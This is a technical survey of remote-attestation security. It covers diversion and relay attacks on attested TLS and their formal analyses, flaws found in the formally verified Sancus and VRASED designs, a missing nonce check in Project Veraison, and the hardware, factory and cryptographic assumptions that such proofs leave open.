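Sardar (2025) adds that evidence generated before the handshake cannot show the program's integrity while it runs. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar still favoured generating evidence during the handshake, because earlier evidence was potentially vulnerable to replay and relay attacks and exchanging evidence after the handshake added delay. Formal analysis later found that diversion and relay attacks also affect evidence sent during the handshake.

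### Diversion: the server's identity is unbound

In Intel's RA-TLS and in TLS-a, a proposal to the IETF, a connection can be diverted to a different machine from the one the client intended. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces this problem to both protocols' use of evidence in place of the usual certificate. The server signs the handshake with a temporary key that the evidence endorses. The client can check that the evidence is intact and belongs to that key, and TLS-a also ensures that it is fresh. But no certificate connects the key to the server's long-term identity.

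The hospital in the example therefore learns that an approved program is at the other end of the connection, but not whether it is running on the chosen provider's server, because the program's measurement is the same hash on every machine. A diversion may do little harm as long as every machine protects its data. But if the protection fails on any one machine, an attacker could direct the hospital's connection there and read the records.

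A client that accepts any genuine machine depends on the security of all of them, so a leaked key does more damage here than in the TPM protocol analysed earlier, where the appraiser challenged one particular TPM. The IETF working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) assumes an adversary who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine in the world. Physical attacks on current processors make this assumption realistic.

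Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif to analyze attested TLS. *Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi et al., 2024) describes preparatory work that included validating a model of TLS 1.3 itself. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa et al., 2025) reports that version 8 of the IETF proposal breaks server authentication. The abstract of *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes a set of modular security goals and a general template for comparing protocols.

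A standard definition called weak agreement requires that, if client A completes a run with server B, then B was previously running the protocol with A. Sardar (2025) objects that this requires the server to agree on the client's identity. An ordinary TLS server does not know who the client is, so the definition would reject connections that work as intended.

The proposed repair is to add attestation to server authentication instead of replacing it, so that an attacker needs the server's certificate key as well as a compromised machine. Sardar (2025) presented this repair to an IETF research group in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* states its finding for "all attested TLS protocols", but the argument applies only to designs that omit an independent server identity, and some older designs include one. A certificate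 identifies a service, not a physical machine, so *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes adding a certificate from the organization that manages the machine.

### Relay: the client's connection is unbound

In a relay attack, an endpoint presents the client with genuine evidence from a different, approved machine. The attack can succeed even if server authentication works correctly and the evidence is fresh, because nothing links the evidence to the keys that encrypt the client's data.

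Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft, summarize a ProVerif study of this problem. The study starts from a protocol that already has the repair for diversion, and asks whether the evidence corresponds to each of three secrets:

- the shared secret *g*^*xy*
- the client's key for handshake messages
- the client's key for application data

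It tests seven binders, values that a server could include in its evidence during the handshake. Four are single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the early exporter, and the server's public key. The other three are combinations of the attestation nonce, the early exporter, and the public key. ProVerif found all seven insecure.

Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the TLS messages. The application keys depend on a hash of the handshake, including the message that carries the evidence. The server must therefore produce the evidence before it can compute those keys, so the evidence cannot contain a value derived from them. Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake may be unable to provide this binding on its own. They also argue that any binder needs a secret shared by the client and server, because an attacker can copy public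 values from one connection to another.

The study assumes that the attacker has obtained the server's temporary signing key, which the evidence endorses. This is a strong assumption, and a critic could object that a virtual machine that leaks this key has already failed. Sardar and colleagues answer that software inside the virtual machine generates the signing key, whereas the processor or its firmware manages the attestation key. A weak random number generator could expose the signing key but leave the attestation key safe, so the machine would still produce valid evidence. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. They do not show that this flaw exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

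The result shows how much depends on one key, but not that an attacker who controls only the network can read a client's data. The model also covers only connections in which the server authenticates itself, and omits handshakes that start from a previously shared key.

### Binding the evidence to one session

TLSLatch is a design that binds evidence to a single TLS connection without changing the application, its certificate or its TLS library. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, begin with the outcome they want to prevent: the client accepts an endpoint that lets the attacker read its request, while the attacker uses the real service to return a normal answer. They describe what an attacker would need in terms of three resources:

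- *T*: the credential that authenticates the service
- *R*: a running machine that the client's attestation policy accepts
- *B*: the secret state that the evidence endorses for receiving data

*T* combined with either *R* or *B* is sufficient. *T* and *R* cover diversion to an accepted machine whose data the attacker can read, while *T* and *B* cover relayed evidence. In several existing designs, the certificate key is also the secret that the evidence endorses, so leaking that one key gives the attacker both *T* and *B*.

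TLSLatch separates the two by binding the evidence to the server's temporary value *Y*. An observer program in the virtual machine records each *Y* that the machine's own TLS software sends, and puts

*b* = Hash(server role, group, *Y*)

into the evidence, where "group" identifies the mathematical group used for the key exchange. Software on the client's computer computes *b* from the *Y* it received and holds back the application's data until the evidence matches.

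Gu and colleagues prove that stealing the certificate key alone does not help an attacker recover a request by this route. For a random secret of *ℓ* bits, the probability of success is at most 2^−*ℓ* plus a negligible amount, which is essentially the chance of guessing it. The proof is handwritten, without a proof tool, and has four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1 | Nobody can forge accepted evidence or find two inputs with the same binding hash |
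| A2 | The observer endorses only a *Y* that the protected TLS software generated and uses, and the matching secrets stay in the virtual machine |
| A3 | The client sends data only after both the evidence and the ordinary TLS checks succeed |
| A4 | TLS 1.3 keeps the request confidential if the session's secrets remain safe |

The argument depends mostly on assumption A2. Anyone on the network can see *Y*, so the binder lacks the shared secret that Sardar and colleagues consider necessary. TLSLatch relies instead on the observer, which does not endorse a *Y* supplied by another program. An error in the observer, the operating system's kernel or the TLS library could invalidate A2. A leak of *y*, the secret corresponding to *Y*, would also defeat the protection, but the server chooses a new *y* for each full handshake.

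The theorem does not cover an attacker who has both the service credential and an accepted machine that discloses its data. It holds only if users turn off session resumption and early data, two TLS features that let a client reconnect or send data sooner. In tests on three client systems, with a server using a Hygon processor, TLSLatch added 2.9–5.8 milliseconds to a small request. A faster batch mode sends data before it checks the evidence, so it can detect a problem only after the data has been disclosed.

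### Evidence about the program that calls an enclave

*PRA-TLS* addresses a different gap. An SGX enclave relies on an ordinary application to supply its inputs and collect its outputs, and a malicious application could change either. The enclave's quote does not identify that application.

PRA-TLS adds a background program, the Attester Daemon, which measures the application while it runs. A TPM signs this measurement together with the appraiser's nonce and a record of the software that started the machine. To show that all this happened on one machine, an enclave beside the daemon encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves from the same publisher on that machine can derive. The main enclave derives the same key and checks the result.

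Tamarin proved that the evidence is fresh, authentic and unaltered, and that it comes from the main enclave's machine. It also showed that the protocol can run to completion, so these properties do not hold trivially.

However, the model represents TLS as a secure channel and omits the enclave's own attestation. It therefore assumes that the appraiser is talking to the right enclave, which diversion and relay attacks put in doubt. The designers justify the omission partly by citing an earlier formal study of RA-TLS, but that study's title refers to vulnerabilities in the protocol. PRA-TLS also trusts the Linux kernel, although SGX was designed to protect enclaves from it. In the prototype, a connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with less than three milliseconds for ordinary TLS with a ready-made certificate.

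### Withdrawals and the IETF drafts

Sardar and colleagues first reported the relay flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and a public vulnerability record followed in March 2026. The designers of the affected IETF draft withdrew it in July. The November 26 version of *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cocos AI and Privasys have switched to providing evidence after the handshake, and that the Confidential Computing Consortium has archived its reference implementation. It lists two remaining implementations as vulnerable, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, both of which follow the withdrawn draft.

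The same document reports 20 published entries in the public vulnerability catalogue and 39 security advisories. Several advisories concern the same flaw in different packages, so these totals overstate the number of separate discoveries. The assessment of Contrast and Private Processing also comes from the researchers who found the flaws.

The IETF has set up the SEAT working group to standardize attested TLS. Sardar (2026), who argued for its creation, says it is the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. An early charter text limited the work to TLS 1.3 and its datagram version, DTLS, and required the protocol to allow fresh evidence for each connection.

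The group has not settled on a protocol. In September 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed one adopted document, on security goals and use cases, and the competing protocol drafts were still individual proposals. One of them, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), succeeds the withdrawn draft. It has a new binder and adds a way to attest again after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later attestation may prevent relays but consider the new binder inadequate because it still contains no shared secret. Ritz has been conducting a separate formal analysis of that binder.

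## Studies that broke verified or reference designs

Researchers found the diversion and relay flaws by analyzing models of attested TLS with symbolic tools. Others started from finished code, some of it with published security proofs, and looked for behavior that the proofs or specifications rule out.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) attacked two designs with security proofs, VRASED and a version of Sancus that allows interrupts while an enclave is running. Both modify the openMSP430 processor. Van Bulck and Piessens had helped to design this version of Sancus and prove it secure. The researchers searched by hand for places where the code might depart from the proofs, then tested their attacks in a cycle-accurate simulation. They found numerous attacks, each of which violated a property that the designers had proved. Some exploited simple programming errors.

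### What the Sancus proof promised

Sancus adds enclaves to the MSP430 microcontroller, and only an enclave's own code can access its data. Its designers also wanted urgent tasks to be able to interrupt an enclave. The processor finishes its current instruction before handling an interrupt, so the delay depends on how many cycles that instruction takes. An attacker who controls a timer can measure the delay to infer which instruction the enclave was executing, and therefore which branch it took after testing a secret. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) gives the example of recovering keystrokes this way.

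The designers added padding to make every interrupt delay the same length. If the longest instruction takes six cycles and an interrupt arrives at the start of a one-cycle instruction, the processor finishes that instruction and waits five more cycles before it responds. A second stage of padding hides the same information when the enclave resumes.

Their theorem compares two mathematical models of the machine, one in which the attacker can use interrupts and one in which it cannot. If an attacker without interrupts cannot tell two enclaves apart, neither can an attacker with interrupts. This property is part of what the designers call full abstraction, and a programmer who relies on it can ignore interrupts when writing an enclave. It does not guarantee that an enclave keeps its secrets. If one branch takes longer than the other, both attackers can see the difference and the theorem still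 holds.

According to Van Bulck, the two models take up about 35 pages, and the proof is handwritten.

### Three causes of failure

Bognar and colleagues trace the failures to three causes: the implementation differs from the model, the model omits something an attacker can do, or the proof contains an error.

Sancus had seven differences between model and implementation, which Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, list as follows:

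| In the model | In the implementation |
|---|---|
| No instruction takes more than six cycles | One takes seven |
| The first instruction after an interrupt takes its usual time | It takes one extra cycle |
| An interrupted enclave resumes only once | It can resume several times |
| The interrupt handler cannot restart the interrupted enclave | It can |
| There is only one enclave | Software can create several |
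| An enclave cannot access unprotected memory | It can |
| An enclave cannot change how interrupts behave | It can |

The seven-cycle instruction copies a value from one place in code memory to another. Padding can only lengthen a delay, so this instruction produces a delay that no other instruction does. Two enclaves that look identical without interrupts may therefore look different with them, contrary to the theorem. The proof assumes that no instruction takes more than six cycles, which is false for openMSP430.

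An omission in the attacker model is harder to notice, because the implementation may still match the model. The most elaborate attack by Bognar and colleagues, a new side channel that uses the DMA controller, probably exploits such an omission. The Sancus theorem is about timer interrupts. VRASED's rules treat DMA only as a way to reach forbidden addresses, so they would not cover a leak through permitted ones.

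Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives an example of the same problem. Researchers proved that the seL4 microkernel keeps programs' data confidential, using about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from the timing of instructions that a processor executes speculatively, appeared four years later. The theorem still holds because seL4's stated assumptions exclude timing leaks, although Böhme describes Spectre as violating seL4's guarantee. Spectre showed that the theorem covers less than people might have assumed from the word "confidentiality".

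For VRASED, the study most clearly challenges the claim by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues that verified software and verified hardware together "guarantee correct implementation of RA [remote attestation] security properties". A reproducible attack on the released code refutes this claim for that release. It need not contradict any NuSMV result, because the monitor can satisfy all ten of its rules even when an axiom about the processor is false, a handwritten step is wrong, or the rules don't cover a kind of attack.

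Bognar and colleagues studied two research prototypes in simulation, and chose them partly because their code was open and their security claims were precise enough to test. Their results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often verified designs fail. They also did not compare the prototypes with unverified designs, which might have had more flaws. They point out that constructing a proof can uncover vulnerabilities that the designers can then fix.

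### Patches and derived designs

Bognar and colleagues published simple patches for the implementation flaws, along with tests that automatically rerun every attack. They describe the patches as ad hoc. Correcting one mismatch does not prevent others, and the patched designs may still contain undiscovered vulnerabilities.

They also warn that the VRASED attacks may affect RATA, APEX and PURE, which reuse its code and rely on its security arguments. They ran most of the attacks only on VRASED, but demonstrated one, against a VRASED extension for secure peripherals, in APEX. Whether each of the other attacks carries over depends on whether the derived design kept the faulty part. The attacks might also apply to CASU and CARAMEL, which the researchers don't list but which reuse parts of VRASED.

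RATA and APEX depend on VRASED in their proofs as well as their code, because their theorems assume that VRASED is secure. If an attack breaks VRASED's implementation, the theorems are still true, but they no longer support conclusions about the implementation. The extensions could still be secure, but showing this would require a different argument.

### Learning a model from the circuit

The manual search did not show how many mismatches remained. Busi, Focardi and Luccio built a tool called ALVIE to search for them systematically. ALVIE runs Sancus and builds a model from what it observes, rather than starting from the designers' model.

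A researcher specifies the actions the attacker and the enclave may take. ALVIE turns these descriptions into programs and runs them in a simulator generated from Sancus's Verilog code. It records what an attacker could see, such as the time on the timer and the contents of registers and unprotected memory. From these runs it learns a finite automaton, which consists of a set of states and the machine's response to each action in each state.

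ALVIE learns four automata, one for each combination of two secrets (0 and 1) and two attackers. The weak attacker can only start the enclave and observe it. The strong attacker can also schedule interrupts, return from them at the wrong moment and re-enter the enclave. A model checker then tests whether

weak(0) ≡ weak(1) ⇒ strong(0) ≡ strong(1)

where ≡ means that the attacker sees the same behavior in both cases. This is the Sancus theorem's promise, applied to particular programs on the actual circuit.

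For example, suppose an enclave writes 42 to unprotected memory and then waits one cycle if the secret is 0, but waits one cycle and then writes if the secret is 1. The weak attacker reads the memory only after the enclave has finished, and finds 42 either way. The strong attacker interrupts after one cycle and can infer the secret from the memory, because the write is complete if the secret is 0 but has not begun if it is 1. ALVIE found this attack, which exploits the sixth mismatch in the table, although the attack was not part of its input.

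ALVIE recovered six of the seven mismatches. It could not find the other because it cannot yet create more than one enclave. It also confirmed that the patch for each of the six stopped the corresponding attack and that no later code change reintroduced it.

On the fully patched version, the strong attacker could still distinguish the two secrets. ALVIE had found two new mismatches:

- When an enclave accesses memory it should not, the chip restarts. In the model, it raises an exception, a signal that transfers control to a handler, which the attacker may have written.
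- An enclave can restart the chip deliberately, which the model forbids.

If one branch restarts the chip before a scheduled interrupt arrives, the interrupt handler never runs, which reveals which branch ran. This works even when both branches eventually restart the chip.

When ALVIE finds nothing, its guarantee is statistical. It tests whether an automaton matches the circuit by comparing them on random sequences of actions. With the settings that Busi, Focardi and Luccio chose, it uses 530 sequences in the first round, 600 in the second, and about 70 more in each later round than in the one before. With at least 99% probability, the finished automaton has at most a 1% chance of being wrong about a sequence sampled the same way.

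However, an attacker does not choose sequences at random, and a rare sequence that the model always gets wrong may be the attack. The search also covers only the actions that the researcher has listed, so Busi, Focardi and Luccio leave out the attacks that Bognar and colleagues attributed to missing attacker capabilities. A clean result from ALVIE is good evidence against the kinds of mismatch it can express, but provides little evidence about others.

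### An error in the Sancus theorem

One way to repair the two new mismatches was to make the implementation follow the model and raise an exception instead of restarting. Researchers who examined that option found that the model was wrong too. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues, 2024) presents a pair of enclaves for which the theorem is false.

The two enclaves run the same code and differ only in their secret. Each tests the secret and then tries to write to memory outside the enclave, which raises an exception once the instruction has finished.

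| | Secret is not 0 | Secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions after the test | Two one-cycle pauses, then a four-cycle write | One six-cycle write |
| Exception without an interrupt | After 6 cycles | After 6 cycles |
| Handler that runs first if an interrupt arrives during the first instruction | Interrupt handler | Exception handler |

Without interrupts, the attacker sees an exception after six cycles in both cases. With an interrupt, the first enclave finishes its pause and the interrupt handler runs. In the second enclave, the interrupt waits for the six-cycle write to finish, and the exception that follows takes precedence. The attacker learns the secret by observing which handler runs.

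Unlike the problem with the seven-cycle instruction, this counterexample follows from the model's own rules, so the theorem was false even for the idealized machine, and its handwritten proof must have contained an error. Busi, Degano and colleagues also reproduced the failure on the published Verilog code. They write that nobody had previously found an oversight in the logic of the Sancus proof. The deductive errors that Bognar and colleagues reported two years earlier must therefore have been in VRASED's argument.

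The repair makes the exception's timing depend on when the offending instruction starts rather than when it ends. In the hardware version, the exception handler always starts six cycles after that instruction begins. As a result, the first enclave's handler runs eight cycles after the test and the second enclave's handler runs six cycles after it, so even an attacker without interrupts can tell the two enclaves apart.

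The repair gives attackers who cannot use interrupts the same leaked information as those who can. This restores the theorem, which is only that interrupts give an attacker no extra power. A programmer can then discover the leak without considering interrupts, but still has to remove it. Busi, Focardi and Luccio suggest a more protective alternative, in which the processor ignores the forbidden access where possible, but this would depart from the model and require a new proof.

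Busi, Degano and colleagues argue that the old proof needs only small adjustments to fit the repaired model. Their argument is also handwritten, and they recommend proof assistants for future work. A proof assistant would probably have caught the error in the old proof, because it would have rejected the step that fails for this pair of enclaves. It would not have caught the seven-cycle instruction, because a machine-checked proof can start from the same false assumption about the processor.

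### Software inside the enclave

Even a correct processor cannot protect an enclave whose own program mishandles an attacker's input. In *Principled Symbolic Validation of Enclaves on Low-End Microcontrollers*, Goossens and Van Bulck (2025) adapted the Pandora tool to look for such errors in Sancus enclaves. Pandora uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknown values in place of its inputs and follows the possible paths. Pandora reports any path on which an attacker's value could make the enclave read from, write to or jump to an address it should not.

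One of the errors was in a library function meant to confirm that a buffer (a block of memory supplied by the caller) was outside the enclave. The function checked only the buffer's two ends. If the enclave occupies addresses 200 to 299, a buffer from 100 to 399 passes this check even though it contains the whole enclave.

Pandora also found errors in the short pieces of code that Sancus's compiler adds wherever execution enters or leaves an enclave. A mistake there affects every enclave built with the compiler. In the newest version of this code, Pandora reported no critical issues, only two warnings about a value that the code restricts properly.

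Over the previous decade, researchers had already found and fixed by hand every real vulnerability that Pandora detected. The result shows that a tool can automate finding such vulnerabilities, but it is weak evidence that the remaining code is safe. Goossens and Van Bulck's version of Pandora does not simulate interrupts, examines one enclave at a time, and skips the instruction that Sancus enclaves use to attest each other. It would therefore miss most of the problems that ALVIE looks for, and ALVIE would miss the faulty buffer check.

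### A missing nonce check in Project Veraison

Attestation can also fail on the appraiser's side. Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of the Verifier role in the IETF architecture, handles each format of evidence with a separate module called a scheme. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that tpm-enacttrust, one of Veraison's schemes for TPM quotes, never compares the nonce in the quote with the nonce Veraison sent.

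Sokolov was testing a way to link TPM quotes to records of AI agents' actions. An earlier demonstration with a simple homemade appraiser had produced four verdicts: good evidence, altered measurements, a forged signature, and a replayed quote. Veraison reproduced the first three. It accepted a correct quote, rejected one whose measurement registers had changed, and rejected one in which Sokolov had altered a single byte. It could not produce the verdict for a replayed quote, for a reason that was visible in the source code.

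In the running example, a regulator using this scheme would accept Monday's quote in reply to Tuesday's nonce, 6350, because the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on the approved list. An attacker needs only one recorded quote and can replay it until the regulator changes the accepted key or measurements.

Veraison's result includes the nonce 6350, which Veraison's general framework copies from its own session record. A reader could easily mistake the nonce for evidence of a check that the scheme never made.

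Veraison's TPM scheme omits the comparison that the freshness lemma for TPM quotes depends on, so a proof about the protocol would not apply to it. Nobody had claimed to have verified Veraison's code, and the finding does not refute any theorem. It is a simple example of a gap between model and implementation in the verifier, which most attestation models assume to be honest and correct.

Sokolov read the code of four other schemes. Those for Arm's PSA and CCA platforms and for AMD's SEV-SNP do compare the nonces. The other TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, does not, although Sokolov did not run it to confirm this.

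The proposed fix adds one line of code that makes the quote's nonce available to Veraison's policy engine and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With the fix in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the same bytes in a new one.

The tests used a software TPM, a program that imitates the chip, so they provide no evidence about the security of any physical TPM. The substitution matters little for the main finding, because the missing comparison is in the appraiser's code, which would treat a quote from a hardware TPM the same way.

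Sokolov reported the problem to the project on June 28, 2026. In July, a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the comparison policy, so users of the scheme should confirm that their installation rejects an old quote.

### Improving the method as well as the code

Böhme draws on an argument by Herley and Van Oorschot, who distinguish deductive statements about a formal system from inductive statements about the world. Whether a chip matches a proof's model is an empirical question that no proof can settle. Herley and Van Oorschot regard this division as permanent. Böhme agrees that a formal guarantee may not hold for the real system, but thinks researchers can keep narrowing the gap between the two.

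Böhme's procedure is to look for evidence against a system judged secure by some method, correct both the system and the method, and repeat. The patches for Sancus and VRASED correct only the system. To correct the method too, the researchers would have to work out why the flaw existed despite the proof, and change how they build or check the next proof.

Extending the padding to seven cycles to cover the seven-cycle instruction would fix the processor, but the designers' original figure of six came from an assumption that nobody had tested. Van Bulck describes a tool that generates every kind of instruction, measures how each one behaves, and passes the results to a compiler and a checking program. The measured durations could replace the assumption in the model, and designers could repeat the measurements whenever the processor changed.

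Published attacks can also serve as regression tests. Bognar and colleagues set theirs to run automatically, and ALVIE can turn each attack it finds into a program that developers can run on later versions. Designers who build on VRASED could run the existing tests on their own code before they rely on its theorem. Testing that an appraiser rejects replayed quotes, altered measurements and bad signatures takes little effort. Tests that used only valid evidence would not have revealed Veraison's missing check.

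Exhaustive measurement requires a simple processor. The openMSP430 has no cache or pipeline (circuitry that overlaps the execution of instructions), so an instruction's duration hardly depends on what ran before it. On a server processor, the duration can depend on earlier instructions and on other programs, so no list of single instructions could capture every case.

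## Hardware assumptions that the proofs leave open

Every proof about attestation relies on assumptions about the hardware, the factory or the cryptography, as the Sancus proof did with instruction times. The table lists ten such assumptions, the evidence available on each in December 2026, and what would add to that evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence today | What would supply more |
|---|---|---|
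| The processor's signals mean what the axioms say | For the openMSP430, a statement without proof; for some other small processors, machine-checked proofs | A proof for the chip in question, valid on every clock cycle |
| The finished chip matches the verified design | Equivalence checks as far as the logic gates; factory tests for defects | Imaging of sample chips, and a record of who handled the rest |
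| Nobody can change the ROM | The way manufacturers make ROM | Inspection of the layout, and attempts to alter real chips |
| A reset erases the registers | The design's source code | A proof for every register, then tests on chips with an unstable power supply |
| The compiler preserves the program's meaning | The compiler's specification and ordinary testing | A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code |
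| Keys are random, unique and secret | Factory procedures | Keys that the chip generates itself; tests of its random number generator |
| The manufacturer endorses only genuine devices | Contracts, audits and reputation | A public log of certificates; a second, independent endorser |
| Timing and power use do not reveal keys | Source code whose steps don't depend on the key; proofs about masking | Information-flow proofs, and measurements on the finished chip |
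| Nobody can induce useful faults | Redundant checks in some designs | Proofs that allow for faults, and laser and voltage tests |
| The cryptography is sound | Years of failed attacks | More analysis, and hardware that can change algorithms |

### From processor signals to a finished chip

Nobody has proved VRASED's axioms about the processor's signals for the openMSP430, but such proofs are now feasible. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified a small Microsoft processor that enforces capabilities in hardware. They translated the official description of its instruction set into a hardware language, then proved that the processor and the description, started in the same state, produce the same sequence of memory reads and writes forever.

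The work exposed about 30 bugs, four of which could give a program more access than its capabilities allowed. One was in the check that an access stays below a region's upper bound, *t*. For an access of *w* bytes, the circuit compared the address with *t* − *w*. With *t* = 0 and *w* = 4, the subtraction wraps around to 2^32 − 4, so almost every address passes.

Ploix and colleagues also verified Ibex, the processor that Microsoft's is derived from and the main core of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They found that after one kind of instruction changed the memory protection settings, Ibex still checked the next instruction against the old ones. They do not consider the bug a significant vulnerability, but extensive testing had not caught it, and an attestation design might rely on such settings to protect its key. lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains OpenTitan, now lists an open-source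 correctness proof for Ibex.

A similar proof for the openMSP430 would support the axiom about memory addresses. The axiom about the program counter would need a stronger proof, because VRASED's monitor reads the counter on every clock cycle, but Ploix and colleagues compare the processor with its description only at certain moments. They also left out debug mode and memory bus errors, and did not complete proofs for multiplication and division. Debug mode matters for attestation because a debug port can often read memory directly.

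All these proofs concern the register-transfer level (RTL), a description of what each register stores at the next clock cycle. Kunz and Stoffel explain in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems* that engineers treat the RTL as the reference for later design steps and for manufacturing. One program converts it into logic gates, another arranges the gates and wires on the chip, and a factory makes the chip from that layout.

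Equivalence checking verifies the conversion from RTL into gates. The checker pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the gate-level design and proves that both always receive the same next value. Suppose the RTL sets *reset* to *a* ∧ *b*, and the conversion program builds ¬(¬*a* ∨ ¬*b*) instead because those gates take up less chip area. The two expressions agree for all four combinations of *a* and *b*, so the checker accepts the conversion. If the program had dropped a negation, the checker would return a combination for which they differ.

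An equivalence proof treats every wire as carrying a 0 or a 1. In a physical chip, a signal takes time to pass through the gates, and if it arrives after the clock ticks, a register may store the wrong value. Engineers check for this separately, using estimates of each gate's delay at different temperatures and voltages.

No proof about a design can show that the factory built that design. Factory tests find accidental defects, but a dishonest employee could add a circuit that reveals the key after one particular 64-bit challenge. A tester trying a billion challenges per second would need 585 years to try them all. Imaging the chip layer by layer could expose the circuit, but it destroys the chip, so the buyer can image only a sample and has to assume that the other chips match.

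De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built VRASED on an FPGA, where the ROM is part of a configuration file, so its contents stay unchanged only if nobody can load a different file. In a mass-produced chip, the physical structure can hold the ROM's contents, so software cannot change them.

### Keys, endorsements and compilers

A ROM whose contents are built into the chip's structure is identical in every chip from a production run, but each attester needs its own key. A manufacturer of VRASED devices would therefore have to store *K* somewhere else, for example in fuses, and write a different value into each chip. VRASED's proof does not cover this step and assumes that only the device and the appraiser have the key. Someone who copied the factory's list of keys could answer any challenge for any device on the list.

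Signature-based designs do not need a key shared with the appraiser, but the manufacturer may still know the signing key. Sakurai notes that the makers of confidential-computing processors know each attestation key, or the secret from which the chip derives it. If the chip generated its own private key and exported only the public half, the manufacturer would have no list of private keys that could be stolen. It could still certify a key that belongs to a software imitation of the chip, and the appraiser would not detect this by verifying the certificate's signature.

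The compiler assumption is the easiest to remove, since seL4 already has proofs about its machine code. However, a verified program usually depends on unverified code around it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that contain formally verified code. Nine were in unverified code. Two of those nine made the signature-checking code violate the standard for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An appraiser would run signature-checking code like this on every quote.

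### Flaws in open roots of trust

A root of trust is the component from which a system's secure boot and attestation start. Most are proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine their designs. The RTL and firmware are public for OpenTitan and for Caliptra, which chipmakers build into data center processors. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this openness as a way for others to verify the chips independently. Outsiders can check the published design, but whether a particular chip matches it depends on how the factory made it.

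MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used AI agents to search OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT, a set of open-source firmware for servers. The agents received each project's threat model, and they tried to reproduce each suspected bug with a test in the project's own simulator or test system. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs:

| Code | Confirmed findings |
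|---|---|
| Caliptra, runtime firmware | 37 |
| Caliptra, ROM and protocols of its control unit | 9 |
| Caliptra, code that derives identities for other components | 0 |
| OpenTitan, first replaceable boot stage | 3 |
| OpenTitan, top-level RTL | 5 |
| OpenPRoT, platform services | 10 |

The findings in RTL and ROM are the most troublesome because a manufacturer cannot change either in a chip it has already made. MacDonald and colleagues withhold the details until the projects have fixed the flaws.

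The number of distinct bugs is probably below 64, because the 37 findings come from repeated scans that may have found the same bug more than once. The count also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding in Caliptra's runtime firmware, they agreed about half the time on whether to count it, and the researchers settled the disputes by rereading the code.

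A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. In a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra, the system found 10 with one language model and 17 with another.

An earlier Caliptra flaw let an unprivileged caller read or write arbitrary memory through DMA, even though the processor executed every instruction correctly and the program did not crash. The firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address the caller supplied. Kunz and Stoffel warn that verifying components one at a time often misses flaws in how hardware modules communicate with each other or with firmware.

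### Side channels and induced faults

Proofs like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex check a processor's results but not how long it takes to produce them. An information-flow proof can cover timing by comparing two runs of a circuit that differ only in a secret and requiring everything an attacker can observe to be identical on every clock cycle. Ploix and colleagues report that one such method, VeriCHERI, found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex that their own proof could not have detected. An attacker could in principle use the leak to learn a little about any word in memory.

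An attestation circuit cannot satisfy the strictest form of this property, because its evidence depends on the key. The engineer has to exempt the evidence, and an exemption that is too broad could hide a real leak.

Information-flow proofs for large circuits also take a lot of work. *SLED-IFV* (2026) uses a language model to suggest how to split the proof into parts and a solver to check the result. A bad suggestion wastes time but does not lead to a false proof, so nobody has to trust the language model.

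These methods model bits and clock cycles but not the chip's power consumption, which an attacker can measure with a probe. Designers often respond with masking, which combines a secret *x* with a random number *m* so that the circuit handles only *x* − *m* modulo some number *q*. If *q* = 7 and *x* = 3, a mask of 1 gives 2 and a mask of 5 gives 5. All seven results are equally likely, so a single result reveals nothing about *x*.

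Later calculations can disturb this balance. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) gives an upper bound on the resulting leakage for common operations in post-quantum hardware, proved with the proof checker Lean. For a chain of *k* operations with a fresh mask between each pair, it proves that at most 2*q*^(2*k*−2) of the *q*^(2*k*−1) possible combinations of masks produce any given result. The probability of that result is therefore at most 2/*q*, so an observation leaks at most one bit, however long the chain is.

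Lean checked the count but not the step that converts it into a probability. The theorem also assumes that the attacker observes only one wire. It doesn't describe how a real circuit draws power, so applying it to a chip requires measurements.

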